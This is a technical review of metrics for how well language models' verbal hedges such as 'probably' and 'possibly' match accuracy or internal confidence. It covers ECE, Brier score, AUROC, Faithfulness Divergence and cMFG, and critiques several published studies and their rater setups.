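AUROC compares each of the 114 correct answers with each of the 86 wrong ones, which makes 9,804 pairs. The correct answer has the stronger marker in 4,504 pairs, and another 2,836 are ties, which count as half, so AUROC = (4,504 + 1,418) / 9,804 = 0.604. Both sets of values rank the markers in the same order, so the AUROC is the same for both. With only 200 answers, the 95% interval runs from about 0.53 to 0.68.

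| Values used | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Survey values | 0.165 | 0.267 | 0.604 |
| Marker accuracies from the same answers | 0 | 0.236 | 0.604 |
| 57% for every answer | 0 | 0.245 | 0.5 |

The last two rows have the same ECE, although one uses the markers and the other ignores them. The Brier score separates them because it is a proper scoring rule. *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) explains that a forecaster gets the best expected score from such a rule only by reporting the probabilities they believe.

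The log score is also proper. It is −ln(p) for a right answer and −ln(1 − p) for a wrong one. It ranks the three rows in the same order as the Brier score (0.788, 0.664 and 0.683) but penalizes confident errors more. A wrong "certain" scores 3.0, while a wrong "possibly" scores 0.51. The score becomes infinite if a marker with a value of 1 is wrong, which makes it awkward for rare markers with fitted values.

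### The same markers on harder questions

Suppose the model then answers 200 harder questions. It uses each marker as often as before, but every marker's accuracy falls by 0.20, so the model gets 74 answers right. The accuracies fitted to the first set are all too high by 0.20, so ECE is 0.20. With the survey values, ECE is 0.305, mostly because the value for "certain" is too high by 0.45 and the value for "probably" is too high by 0.35.

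Fitted values don't necessarily hold up better than survey values when the questions change. The survey values here were mostly too high already, so harder questions increased their error. If every marker's accuracy had instead risen by 0.20, ECE would be 0.125 with the survey values and still 0.20 with the fitted ones.

A constant 57% also has an ECE of 0.20 on the harder set, so ECE doesn't show that the markers are still useful. The AUROC of 0.609 does show this. The fitted values also have a slightly better Brier score than the constant, 0.264 compared with 0.273.

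"Possibly" and "not sure" add as much to the survey-value ECE on the harder set as on the first, because ECE ignores the direction of an error. Their survey values were 0.10 too low on the first set and are 0.10 too high on the harder one. Readers need to know the direction because the model's answers deserved more trust than its words suggested on the first set and less on the harder one.

### Which figures to report

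A study of what users will believe should report the signed gap between survey value and accuracy for each marker, with ECE as a summary. A developer using the markers inside a system should calculate each marker's accuracy on one set of answers, then report the Brier score on another set alongside the score for a constant prediction. Both reports should include AUROC and the table of counts, which lets readers substitute a different survey.

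ECE and AUROC can also rank real models differently. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on human ratings to convert an answer's wording into a confidence score. They used it to score answers to SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, from models that had not been asked to hedge. Qwen3-235B had a better ECE than GPT-5 mini (0.297 against 0.484) but a worse AUROC (0.51 against 0.76). Someone comparing the two by ECE alone would choose Qwen3-235B, even though its wording barely helped users distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

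Part of that difference may come from refusals. Tao and colleagues leave them out of ECE but include them in AUROC with a confidence of 0. If the model in the invented example had also refused 50 questions, and the refusals counted as wrong answers, AUROC would rise from 0.604 to 0.75 while ECE stayed at 0.165. Knowing when to refuse is valuable, but it is a different skill from choosing between "probably" and "possibly", so papers should give AUROC both with and without refusals.

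### Giving a phrase a spread of values

All of these scores treat "probably" as if it meant exactly 70% to everyone. Wang, Lam and colleagues, in *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, instead give each phrase a probability distribution, usually a beta distribution, which is a flexible curve between 0 and 1. This distinguishes "exactly equal probability" from "maybe". Both might average 50%, but "maybe" has a wider curve.

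To compute ECE, they divide the scale into bins and split each answer among them. If 30% of the curve for "probably" lies between 0.7 and 0.8, every answer with "probably" contributes 0.3 of an answer to that bin. With wₙₘ as the share of answer n in bin m, the formulas are

accₘ = Σₙ wₙₘyₙ / Σₙ wₙₘ

ECE = Σₘ (Σₙ wₙₘ / N) × |accₘ − confₘ|

where yₙ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and confₘ is the average confidence within the bin. If every phrase has a single value, each share is 0 or 1 and this is the ordinary ECE.

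If a model hedges every answer with "probably" and is right 70% of the time, and people's readings of the word are spread evenly from 50% to 90%, the average reading is 70%, so the ordinary ECE is 0. The new version splits every answer equally among four bins, so each bin has an accuracy of 0.70. The bins' average confidences are 0.55, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.85, which differ from that accuracy by 0.15, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.15. The average of these gaps gives an ECE of 0.10. Finer bins give the same result.

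That 0.10 is reasonable if the spread represents different readers. Someone who takes "probably" to mean 55% trusts the model too little, someone who takes it to mean 85% trusts it too much, and the average reader is off by 10 points. But Wang and colleagues also want the curve to cover the range that one person has in mind. The 0.10 is harder to interpret in that case, because nobody has misjudged the model if everyone takes "probably" to mean "somewhere between 50% and 90%".

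The new ECE can also be 0 when the ordinary one is large. Suppose a model uses two phrases equally often. The curve for one rises in a straight line from 0% to 100% confidence and averages 67%, while the other falls in a straight line and averages 33%. If every answer with the first phrase is right and every answer with the second is wrong, accuracy matches confidence in every bin and the new ECE is 0. The ordinary ECE, which uses only the averages, is 0.33. ECEs of different kinds therefore shouldn't be compared across papers.

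### Changing the words

An overconfident numerical forecast can be corrected by lowering the number, but there is no word for "likely, minus 8 points". Wang and colleagues correct a speaker by replacing some phrases with others. They first work out what each replacement would do to ECE:

cost of replacing k with l = (ECE after the replacement − current ECE) / share of answers using k

An optimal transport algorithm, which finds the most efficient way to move quantities from one set of places to another, then calculates what share of each phrase's uses to replace. It includes a penalty for changing the overall mix of phrases too much. The result is advice such as "change 30% of your uses of 'likely' to 'maybe'".

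Single survey values are enough to show the effect in the 200 answers. Replacing every "certain" with "probably" lowers ECE from 0.165 to 0.09, so the cost is (0.09 − 0.165) / 0.3 = −0.25. The Brier score improves from 0.267 to 0.248. But AUROC falls from 0.604 to 0.567, because the reader can no longer tell the 70% accurate answers from the 55% accurate ones. Wang and colleagues warn about this loss and advise against turning every "present" in a medical report into "maybe".

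A test of the method on radiologists used 2,662 pairs of chest X-ray and CT reports from one Boston hospital. The two scans in each pair were taken within 12 hours of each other. The X-ray report served as the prediction, and the CT report served as the truth because CT scans are more detailed. CT reports contain hedges too, so an uncertain CT finding counted as partly true. The curves for the phrases came from a survey of 142 radiologists.

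The radiologists tended to be underconfident with weak phrases such as "possibly" and overconfident with strong ones such as "likely". They were also underconfident about common findings such as atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung) and overconfident about ambiguous ones such as infection. For edema (fluid in the lungs), the method recommended "may" in place of "present" and "likely". For atelectasis, the paper's text recommends "may" in place of "absent", but a figure caption has it replacing "present". Only replacing "absent" makes sense as a correction for underconfidence.

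These replacements improved ECE and the Brier score on held-out reports. However, the researchers only applied them to existing reports, and no radiologist tried to follow the advice. A Llama 3 8B model extracted the findings and phrases from the reports. Its accuracy on a hand-labelled sample was 97% for X-rays and 91% for CTs, so some of the findings used as ground truth are wrong.

The tests on language models date from 2024. Each model chose one of 12 phrases to go with its answer to a science question (SciQ) or to a question designed to elicit popular misconceptions (TruthfulQA). For this comparison, Wang and colleagues reduced each curve to its average. The last column, calculated from the accuracies they report, gives the Brier score for assigning every answer a probability equal to the model's overall accuracy.

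| Model and questions | ECE before | ECE after | Brier before | Brier after | Brier for a constant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, SciQ | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, SciQ | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, SciQ | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o, TruthfulQA | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, TruthfulQA | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
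| Gemini 1.5 Pro, TruthfulQA | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.22 |

Changing the phrases helped a lot where calibration was bad but didn't help where it was already good. On TruthfulQA, the original phrases did much worse than a constant, and the replacements did slightly better than one. So most of the improvement came from sounding less sure in general, and only a little came from telling right answers from wrong ones.

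The values in this test also came from GPT-4o, which wrote the 12 phrases and their curves. ECE on TruthfulQA was 0.37 to 0.44 when the models chose from phrases with curves based on a survey of 123 people, and 0.25 to 0.30 when they chose from GPT-4o's phrases. Wang and colleagues take this as a reason to let models propose their own phrases. But the phrases and the curves changed together, so we can't tell from this comparison which change lowered the ECE. A good score with GPT-4o's values also doesn't mean that people would read the phrases that way.

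### Scoring a reader's surprise

A distribution can also describe how sure a whole answer sounds, even when the answer combines two markers. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) fits a beta distribution to several ratings of each answer. Beta(α, β) has an average of α / (α + β). The sum α + β, called the concentration, is high when the raters agree. For example, ratings with an average of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.12 give Beta(8, 2), which has a concentration of 10.

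Their new score is Faithfulness Divergence, or FD. Despite its name, it compares an answer's wording with whether the answer was right, while faithfulness usually means agreement with the model's internal confidence. It treats the curve as a reader's belief before learning the truth. A right answer then adds 1 to α and a wrong one adds 1 to β, and the score is the size of this change multiplied by the concentration:

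FD = (α + β) × KL(new curve ‖ old curve)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. For a wrong answer, with κ = α + β, the formula becomes

FD = κ × [ln(κ/β) + H(β) − H(κ)]

where H(n) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n for whole numbers. For a right answer, α replaces β. With Beta(8, 2), a wrong answer costs 10 × (1.609 + 1.5 − 2.929) = 1.80 and a right one costs 0.12.

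Yeh and colleagues want a score to penalize a confident error more when readers agree on how confident it sounded, and FD does this. They compare it with other scores on four groups of answers by Llama 3.1 8B, and argue that only FD ranks them correctly. But FD gives right answers that sounded 45% sure a worse score (0.550) than wrong answers that sounded 66% sure (0.486), because the raters agreed less about how sure the wrong answers sounded. An extension of the Brier score ranks these two groups the other way round, and most users would probably agree with it.

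The fitting rules also give poor results when raters agree completely. Nine ratings of exactly 0.8 get a concentration of 9, but nine ratings around 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.05 get 63, even though a higher concentration should mean closer agreement. If all nine ratings are 100%, β becomes one millionth and a wrong answer gets a penalty of about 119. A few such answers could easily dominate an average.

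### What FD rewards

A good score should be best for a model that sounds exactly as sure as it ought to be. Yeh and colleagues don't report a test of this, but it follows from their formula. Suppose that 80% of a model's answers are right and the concentration stays at 10. The table shows what the model pays on average for sounding more or less sure:

| Average confidence conveyed | FD if wrong | FD if right | Average FD when 80% are right |
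| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 3.74 | 0.05 | 0.790 |
| 0.8 | 1.80 | 0.12 | 0.457 |
| 0.7 | 1.08 | 0.21 | 0.381 |
| 0.6 | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.396 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.475 |

The honest wording gets a penalty of 0.457, but the model can lower this to 0.381 by sounding only 70% sure. The penalty is lowest at about 67%, and even at 60% it is lower than for the honest wording.

At high concentrations, a simple approximation shows why the best wording conveys a confidence closer to 50% than the true accuracy. If an answer conveys a confidence of μ, the penalty is about half the odds, μ / [2(1 − μ)], when the answer is wrong, and about half the inverse, (1 − μ) / (2μ), when it is right. The average penalty is lowest when the odds conveyed are the square root of the true odds. An accuracy of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so the best wording conveys 2 to 1, or 67%. An accuracy of 90% means odds of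 9 to 1, so the best wording conveys 3 to 1, or 75%. When fewer than half of the answers are right, the best wording conveys a confidence above the accuracy, which is again closer to 50%.

Under the same approximation, an honest model has an average penalty of 0.5 whatever its accuracy, the same as a model that always sounds 50% sure. At a concentration of 10, an honest model's average penalty is 0.42 if it is right 90% of the time and 0.47 if it is right 70% of the time, compared with 0.475 for a model that always sounds 50% sure. FD therefore detects severe overconfidence well but barely rewards a model for sounding more confident when it is more likely to be right.

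Yeh and colleagues say that FD is a diagnostic tool, not a proper scoring rule, and that it should appear alongside calibration measures. Another formula of this kind probably wouldn't solve the problem. *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2023) concludes that no loss function seems to reward honest reporting of a whole distribution when the only evidence is a single outcome.

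A score can't always reward an honest report of the spread. Each answer is either right or wrong, so the expected penalty for any report depends only on the average of the true distribution. Two different distributions with the same average therefore have the same best report, which can't be honest for both. One of the theorems by Bengs and colleagues seems too broad, because a Brier score computed from the average alone meets the theorem's first set of conditions and still rewards an honest average. That score ignores the spread, which is probably the safest choice for hedges too. The spread is worth reporting, but it can't be checked against right and wrong answers.

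### Rewriting the answers

Yeh and colleagues use their curves to rewrite answers so that each sounds as sure as it should. For each question, they sample 20 answers, group them by meaning and take one from the largest group. They then estimate how confident it should sound from one of three signals: how sure the answer sounds, the probability the model gave to its words, or how many of the 20 answers agree.

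Next, they adjust the average of that estimate with Platt scaling, a two-parameter correction fitted to right and wrong answers on the first 30% of each dataset. They then search a list of phrases for the five whose curves best match the adjusted curve. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, rewrites the answer using those phrases.

The tests covered five open models and three datasets, which were MMLU, TruthfulQA and SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about given passages. The table shows the average reduction in FD and in ECE (the version for distributions), along with AUROC, for two of the signals:

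| Signal and dataset | FD reduced by | ECE reduced by | AUROC before | AUROC after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How sure it sounds, MMLU | 11% | 38% | 0.513 | 0.533 |
| How sure it sounds, SQuAD 2.0 | 62% | 43% | 0.498 | 0.488 |
| How sure it sounds, TruthfulQA | 61% | 40% | 0.610 | 0.600 |
| Agreement of 20 answers, MMLU | 22% | 50% | 0.513 | 0.636 |
| Agreement of 20 answers, SQuAD 2.0 | 66% | 59% | 0.498 | 0.588 |
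| Agreement of 20 answers, TruthfulQA | 66% | 45% | 0.610 | 0.664 |

On SQuAD 2.0, the first signal reduced FD by 62% and ECE by 43%, while AUROC stayed at chance. The rewritten answers were much less overconfident, but their wording still didn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. When the signal was the agreement among 20 answers, AUROC rose on all three datasets, so the wording gained information about which answers were right. This version requires generating 20 answers per question.

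The final FD values fit the calculation above. With the agreement signal, FD fell from between 1.27 and 2.27 to between 0.46 and 0.50 for every model on SQuAD 2.0 and TruthfulQA. Always sounding 50% sure would give an FD of 0.475 at a concentration of 10, and between 0.46 and 0.49 at concentrations from 6 to 20. A program that made every answer sound 50% sure could probably have matched the headline reduction of 66%.

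The gains were also uneven, despite the paper's statement that the method "consistently improves" both measures. FD rose in 3 of the 45 combinations of model, dataset and signal, all on MMLU. With one signal, GPT-OSS-20B's FD more than doubled, from 0.579 to 1.333.

Yeh and colleagues compare their rewriting method with asking the model to hedge when it is uncertain. Asking for hedges changed FD and ECE very little for most models, but the comparison favours rewriting, because only rewriting learned from answers marked right or wrong. Lowering confidence across all answers doesn't improve AUROC. On that measure, asking for hedges scored higher on all three datasets (0.565, 0.521 and 0.627) than rewriting based on how sure the answer sounds. Rewriting based on the agreement among 20 answers scored highest.

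### Raters that also built the phrase list

Three small language models, Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, rated how sure each answer sounded before and after rewriting. No human rated the rewritten answers. The same three models had supplied the curves for the phrase list by rating sentences such as "The neighbour is home" with each phrase added. All three are also among the five models being tested. So is GPT-OSS-20B, which wrote those sentences, rewrote the answers and marked them right or wrong.

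Suppose the raters take "possibly" to mean 60%, while people take it to mean 40%. The list records 60%, so the program adds "possibly" to answers that warrant 60% confidence. The raters read those answers as 60% confident and the score is perfect, but people read them as 40% confident. The test can detect a rewriter that ignores its instructions, but not a list that misstates how people interpret hedges. Yeh and colleagues report a correlation above 0.9 between the intended confidence and the raters' reading of the rewritten answers, which shows that the program and its raters assign similar confidence to the same hedges.

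This doesn't affect every result equally. The AUROC gains from the agreement signal should hold even with a biased rater, provided the rater puts phrases in roughly the human order. The reductions in ECE and FD are much less secure because they depend on the scores themselves. The raters' instructions also affect the baseline, because they say that an answer without hedges should score close to 100. On MMLU, the original prompt asked for only the letter of the answer, which left no room for hedges, so some of the overconfidence that the rewriting removed came from the raters' instructions.

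Yeh and colleagues compared their raters with the human ratings from Tao and colleagues and found a rank correlation of 0.85. This suggests that the raters order the phrases much as people do. But the correlation would be the same if every rating were 15 points too high, and the raters' prompt already contained averages and standard deviations from the same human dataset. Mistral 7B and an older Llama 8B were also among the worst in the earlier tests of whether models use probability words consistently.

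Tao and colleagues measured such errors for larger models. When they asked GPT-5 directly how confident an answer sounded, its mean squared error against the average human ratings was 183, or a typical error of about 14 points. Their own small model, trained on human ratings, was typically off by about 7. With the agreement signal, the rewriting reduced ECE by roughly 10 to 19 points, so a consistent rater bias of 14 points could account for much of that gain or make it look smaller than it was.

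The human data understates how much people disagree about what a phrase means, which the concentration in FD is meant to capture. Tao and colleagues collected 50,000 ratings, then dropped those more than one standard deviation from the average for their confidence level, leaving 12,762. This removes ratings from careless workers, but also from honest readers who interpret a phrase unusually. The averages may still be good.

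*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) takes the values in its phrase list from people. It combines the ratings by Tao and colleagues with the survey of 123 people that Wang and colleagues used, sorts the phrases into steps of 5 percentage points, and gives the rewriting model 20 phrases from the right step. Because the values come from people, a language model's misreading of "possibly" can't determine which step the word goes in. Researchers would still have to test on readers whether the rewritten answers mislead people less, and a few hundred answers with several readers each would be enough to detect a bias of 10 points.

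## Scoring hedges against the model's internal confidence

The scores in the previous section compare a model's wording with the truth. Yona and colleagues argue for comparing it with the model's own confidence instead. They say that a model that can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones can be calibrated only by hedging all of them equally, which would make hedging useless. They also argue that a model's own uncertainty is "in principle always available to the model."

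Their second reason is a thought experiment in which a model trained on conspiracy channels has become very confident of a false claim. To be calibrated, the model would have to write that it isn't sure of the claim, which would misrepresent its internal state.

The first argument seems overstated. If 60% of a model's answers are right and it can't tell which, a 60% hedge on every answer won't help a reader choose between them, but it does show how far to trust the model. The model also may not have access to its own uncertainty while writing. Researchers estimate that uncertainty by collecting many answers to the same question, whereas the model is writing only one.

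### From one answer to a score

In an example by Yona and colleagues, a model calls Barack Obama an American politician and then says he was born in 1961, hedging the year with "I think" and "I'm not sure". A second model, acting as judge, splits this response into two claims and rates how decisive, or sure, each one sounds from 0 to 1. Suppose it rates the claim that Obama is an American politician 1.0 and the claim about his birth year 0.5.

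To estimate confidence, they ask the original question another 20 times, and the judge checks each new answer for a contradiction:

confidence = 1 − (number of contradicting answers / 20)

Confidence is 1 minus the share of answers that contradict the claim. If 18 answers are compatible with 1961 and two give 1962, the confidence is 0.9. "August 4, 1961" counts as compatible because it adds detail without contradicting the year. The paper's text mistakenly calls confidence the share of answers that contradict the claim, but its formula is correct.

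The gap for the birth year is |0.5 − 0.9| = 0.4, so that claim has a faithfulness of 0.6. If the model was fully confident that Obama is a politician, the gap for that claim is 0 and the whole response scores 1 − (0 + 0.4)/2 = 0.8. Stating the year flatly would have left a gap of 0.1, so the hedge made the response less faithful.

Twenty samples give a rough estimate of a model's confidence. If the true confidence is 50% and the model words its answers to match exactly, the estimate will still be off by about 9 percentage points on average, so the model will score about 0.91 instead of 1.

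The estimate also depends on the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choices are. Suppose a model chooses between two one-word answers with probabilities of 60% and 40% at a temperature of 1. At 0.5, the probabilities become 69% and 31%, and at 0 the model always gives the more likely answer. The same hedge would have to match a confidence of 60%, 69% or 100%, although the model hasn't changed. Papers that report faithfulness should report the temperature too.

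### Averaging across confidence levels

A model that is nearly always confident can get a high average faithfulness without ever hedging. Suppose it states 1,000 answers flatly. Its confidence is 0.95 on 900 of them. On the other 100, its confidence is spread evenly over lower levels and averages 0.45. Its average faithfulness is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.90.

Yona and colleagues therefore sort the answers into ten groups by confidence, average the faithfulness within each group, and average the ten results. They call the result the conditional mean faithful generation score, or cMFG. The same model now scores 0.5, since its unhedged wording fits the top group well and the bottom group badly. However, the 100 less confident answers determine nine tenths of the score, so a few odd answers in a small group can change it noticeably.

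They treat 0.5 as the baseline for a model whose wording ignores its confidence, either because it is always decisive or because it picks a level of decisiveness at random. But some ways of ignoring confidence score much higher. These values follow from the formula if all ten groups contain answers:

| Wording | cMFG |
| --- | --- |
| Always flat | 0.50 |
| Flat or "impossible", by coin toss | 0.50 |
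| Any level from 0 to 1, equally often | 0.67 |
| Always sounds 50% sure | 0.75 |
| Always matches the confidence | 1.00 |

A model that answers "maybe" to every question can score 0.75, because its wording is never more than 0.5 away from its confidence. No other strategy that ignores confidence scores higher on average, so a score above 0.75 shows that the wording contains some information about confidence. A lower score doesn't rule that out, but showing it then requires a correlation between decisiveness and confidence across individual answers.

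### The first results

In 2024, Yona and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three sizes of Gemini on two sets of factual questions. PopQA asks about many obscure people and works, while Natural Questions consists of real user queries. The table gives the range of cMFG across the five models:

| Instruction | PopQA | Natural Questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Just answer | 0.52–0.54 | 0.54–0.57 |
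| Be less specific if unsure | 0.51–0.53 | 0.53–0.54 |
| Hedge if unsure | 0.51–0.70 | 0.53–0.59 |
| Hedge if unsure, with four examples | 0.52–0.63 | 0.53–0.57 |

With the plain instruction, none of the models hedged at all, even when their repeated answers disagreed. Gemini Ultra scored highest, at 0.70, when asked to hedge, but adding examples to the prompt reduced its score to 0.53. Even 0.70 is lower than the score for saying "maybe" every time. Plots of individual answers for two of the best combinations showed only a weak correlation between decisiveness and confidence, so the models hedged some answers they were confident in and stated some uncertain ones without hedging.

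These scores exclude refusals, so a model gets no credit for declining to answer when it is unsure. Refusals rose from 1% with the plain instruction to 10% with the request to hedge.

### Prompting for faithful hedges

Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, extended the test to 16 models and ten datasets, with 1,000 questions from each dataset. They also replaced the 2024 study's judge. That judge had agreed with human ratings in that study's validation, but when they tested the same setup on 300 hedged answers, its correlation with human ratings was only 0.21, compared with 0.67 for their new judge. Even with the new judge, the ratings of individual answers are still fairly noisy.

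The models' average cMFG ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 without a request to hedge, and from 0.50 to 0.62 with the best of four simple requests. The second range is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the best prompt for each model and dataset after seeing the scores.

Some of the low averages seem to come from measurement problems. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash both scored 0.00 on a set of questions about detecting hallucinations. That score would mean wording and confidence were at opposite extremes in practically every answer, which is hard to believe. Without that dataset, GPT-4o mini's average with no request rises from 0.45 to 0.50, the score of a model that never hedges.

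Liu, Yona and colleagues then had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet write longer system prompts. Some told the model that it was very good at sensing its own uncertainty, some gave examples of hedging language, and others did both. These are the cMFG scores on PopQA:

| Model | Simple request | Examples only | Self-awareness only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.69 | 0.72–0.73 |
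| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.60–0.61 | 0.63–0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.73 | 0.72–0.74 |

Examples of hedging alone produced about half of the improvement or more, although the paper calls the claim of self-awareness crucial. None of the scores exceeds 0.75, so part of the gain could come from models sounding less sure in general. The self-awareness prompt that Liu and Cohan tried on Llama 3.1 8B also made the confidence behind different markers more similar in three other models, which would happen if the prompt led models to hedge more often without choosing their hedges more carefully.

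Human annotators preferred the answers from the new prompts to those from the simple request in 83% of comparisons. This is encouraging, but annotators can prefer an answer and still misjudge the model's confidence from it.

The paper also reports that methods designed to align confidence with accuracy harm faithfulness, but its results clearly support this for only two of the three methods tested. Those two reduced cMFG sharply, to between 0.10 and 0.29. The third, temperature scaling, raised cMFG in 8 of 16 combinations of model and dataset, left it unchanged in 3 and lowered it in 5.

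### Training on the model's own uncertainty

Eikema and colleagues trained models to hedge without labeling which answers were right. They took 5,654 questions from PopQA and sampled ten answers to each from the model being trained. For every answer, they calculated how often the other nine contradicted it, chose the matching phrase from their nine-step survey-based scale, and added it to the answer. They then trained the model on these hedged answers.

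In one version, another language model wove the phrase into the sentence ("It is very likely that Woody Allen was the director"). In the other, a program added a second sentence such as "It is very likely." The table shows cMFG on 932 separate PopQA questions:

| Model version | Tülu 3 8B | OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 13B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original, just answering | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Original, asked to hedge | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
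| Trained, hedge at the end | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Trained, hedge woven in | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

The two OLMo models exceed 0.75 with woven-in hedges, so their wording must reflect their confidence to some extent. The training also worked on other questions, with OLMo 2 13B scoring 0.76 on Natural Questions and 0.77 on TriviaQA. These results are the best evidence in these studies that a model can learn to convey its uncertainty in a single answer, without sampling 20 more.

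Eikema and colleagues also trained OLMo 2 13B to predict its confidence as a number, which raised the PopQA score to 0.81. About four-fifths of those predictions were between 20% and 70%, and none exceeded 80%. A predictor can score well on this measure without ever predicting high confidence, again because values near the middle are never far wrong.

The hedges are less convincing as English. In the woven-in version, 34% of OLMo 2 13B's answers on PopQA contained "impossible" and another 20% "almost impossible". Asked who directed *Two of Us*, the model replied that it was unlikely to be Bryan Elsley. This may accurately describe how rarely the model gives that name, but the user gets a denial instead of an answer. Saying "I don't know, but my best guess is Bryan Elsley" would convey the same doubt more usefully.

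The evaluation couldn't detect this problem. GPT-5 rated decisiveness using examples from the same scale, so it gave "impossible" the intended low value. The accuracy check only tested whether the correct name appeared in the text, so "It is impossible that Woody Allen directed it" would count as a right answer if Allen was the director.

Even by that lenient check, accuracy fell slightly with woven-in hedges, from 23.6% to 21.9% on PopQA and from 44.7% to 41.4% on Natural Questions. The loss on Natural Questions was larger, 6.6 points, compared with the original model when asked to hedge.

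### Giving each marker the model's own value

All of these scores depend on how people read hedges. The marker values that Liu and Cohan use do not, because they are averages of the model's own confidence:

value of a marker = (1/S) × Σ confidence in each sentence containing the marker

If a model writes "perhaps" in three sentences with confidences of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, the value of "perhaps" is their average, 0.9. The model passes if this value stays about the same on new questions and differs from the values of its other markers.

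The study tested 13 models on 11 datasets, including ones on obscure facts, science exams and common sense, with up to 5,000 questions from each part of a dataset. It estimated the models' confidence from 20 extra answers per question.

The table's first two columns show the average gap between a marker's value and the model's confidence in individual sentences, on new questions from the same dataset or a different one. The spread is the standard deviation of the marker values within a dataset, divided by their mean. The last two columns show how similarly the markers rank on different datasets, first with plain answers as a category and then without them.

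| Model | Error, same task | Error, other tasks | Spread | Rank agreement | Without plain answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
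| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

The error is 0.08 to 0.16 within a task and 0.12 to 0.29 across tasks. Liu and Cohan write that larger models in each family consistently have smaller errors. Across tasks, this is true of Qwen3, but GPT-5 and GPT-5 Nano have the same error, and GPT-5 Mini has a smaller one.

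A small error isn't necessarily a good sign. The two Gemini 3 models have the smallest errors, but also the smallest spread, at 0.08. If a model's markers all go with nearly the same confidence, a single number for every sentence would predict that confidence about as well as the markers do. (The paper's text gives the range of spreads as 0.17 to 0.29, which leaves out these two models and GPT-5.)

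The values for Qwen3-32B show what this bunching looks like:

| Marker | SimpleQA | PopQA | Hallucination detection | SciQ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probably | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Likely | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| Presumably | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Apparently | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| Might | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| Possibly | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.86 |

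The model is much more confident when it uses "possibly" on science questions than when it uses "probably" on obscure facts. The subject of the question therefore predicts this model's confidence better than the choice between the two words does. On SimpleQA, "might" goes with the highest confidence, but only 0.03 above "probably". The model does separate its hedges well on the hallucination questions, where its confidence is far lower with "possibly" than with the other hedges.

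### Why the rankings look stable

Leaving out plain answers lowers rank agreement for 11 of the 13 models and reduces the median from 0.77 to 0.39. An invented example shows how one category can have such a large effect. Suppose a model's plain answers have the highest confidence on two datasets, followed by hedges A, B, C and D on the first and B, D, A and C on the second. The rank correlation is exactly 0 without plain answers, but 0.5 with them because they rank first both times.

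Liu and Cohan's figures may also be higher because they average the correlations using Fisher's transformation, a standard method that gives extra weight to values near 1 or −1. Correlations of 0 and 0.99 average to 0.87 this way, compared with 0.50 for the ordinary mean. Two datasets that share only a few markers can easily have a near-perfect correlation by chance, and one such pair could strongly affect the average.

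This helps explain why the study of marker accuracy by Liu, Zong and colleagues found an average rank correlation of only 0.21. They told models to use exactly one marker in every answer, so plain answers were probably too rare to strengthen the correlation. Llama 3.1 8B, which appears in both studies, had a rank correlation of 0.11 in their study. In the later study, its correlation was 0.46 with plain answers included and 0.18 without them.

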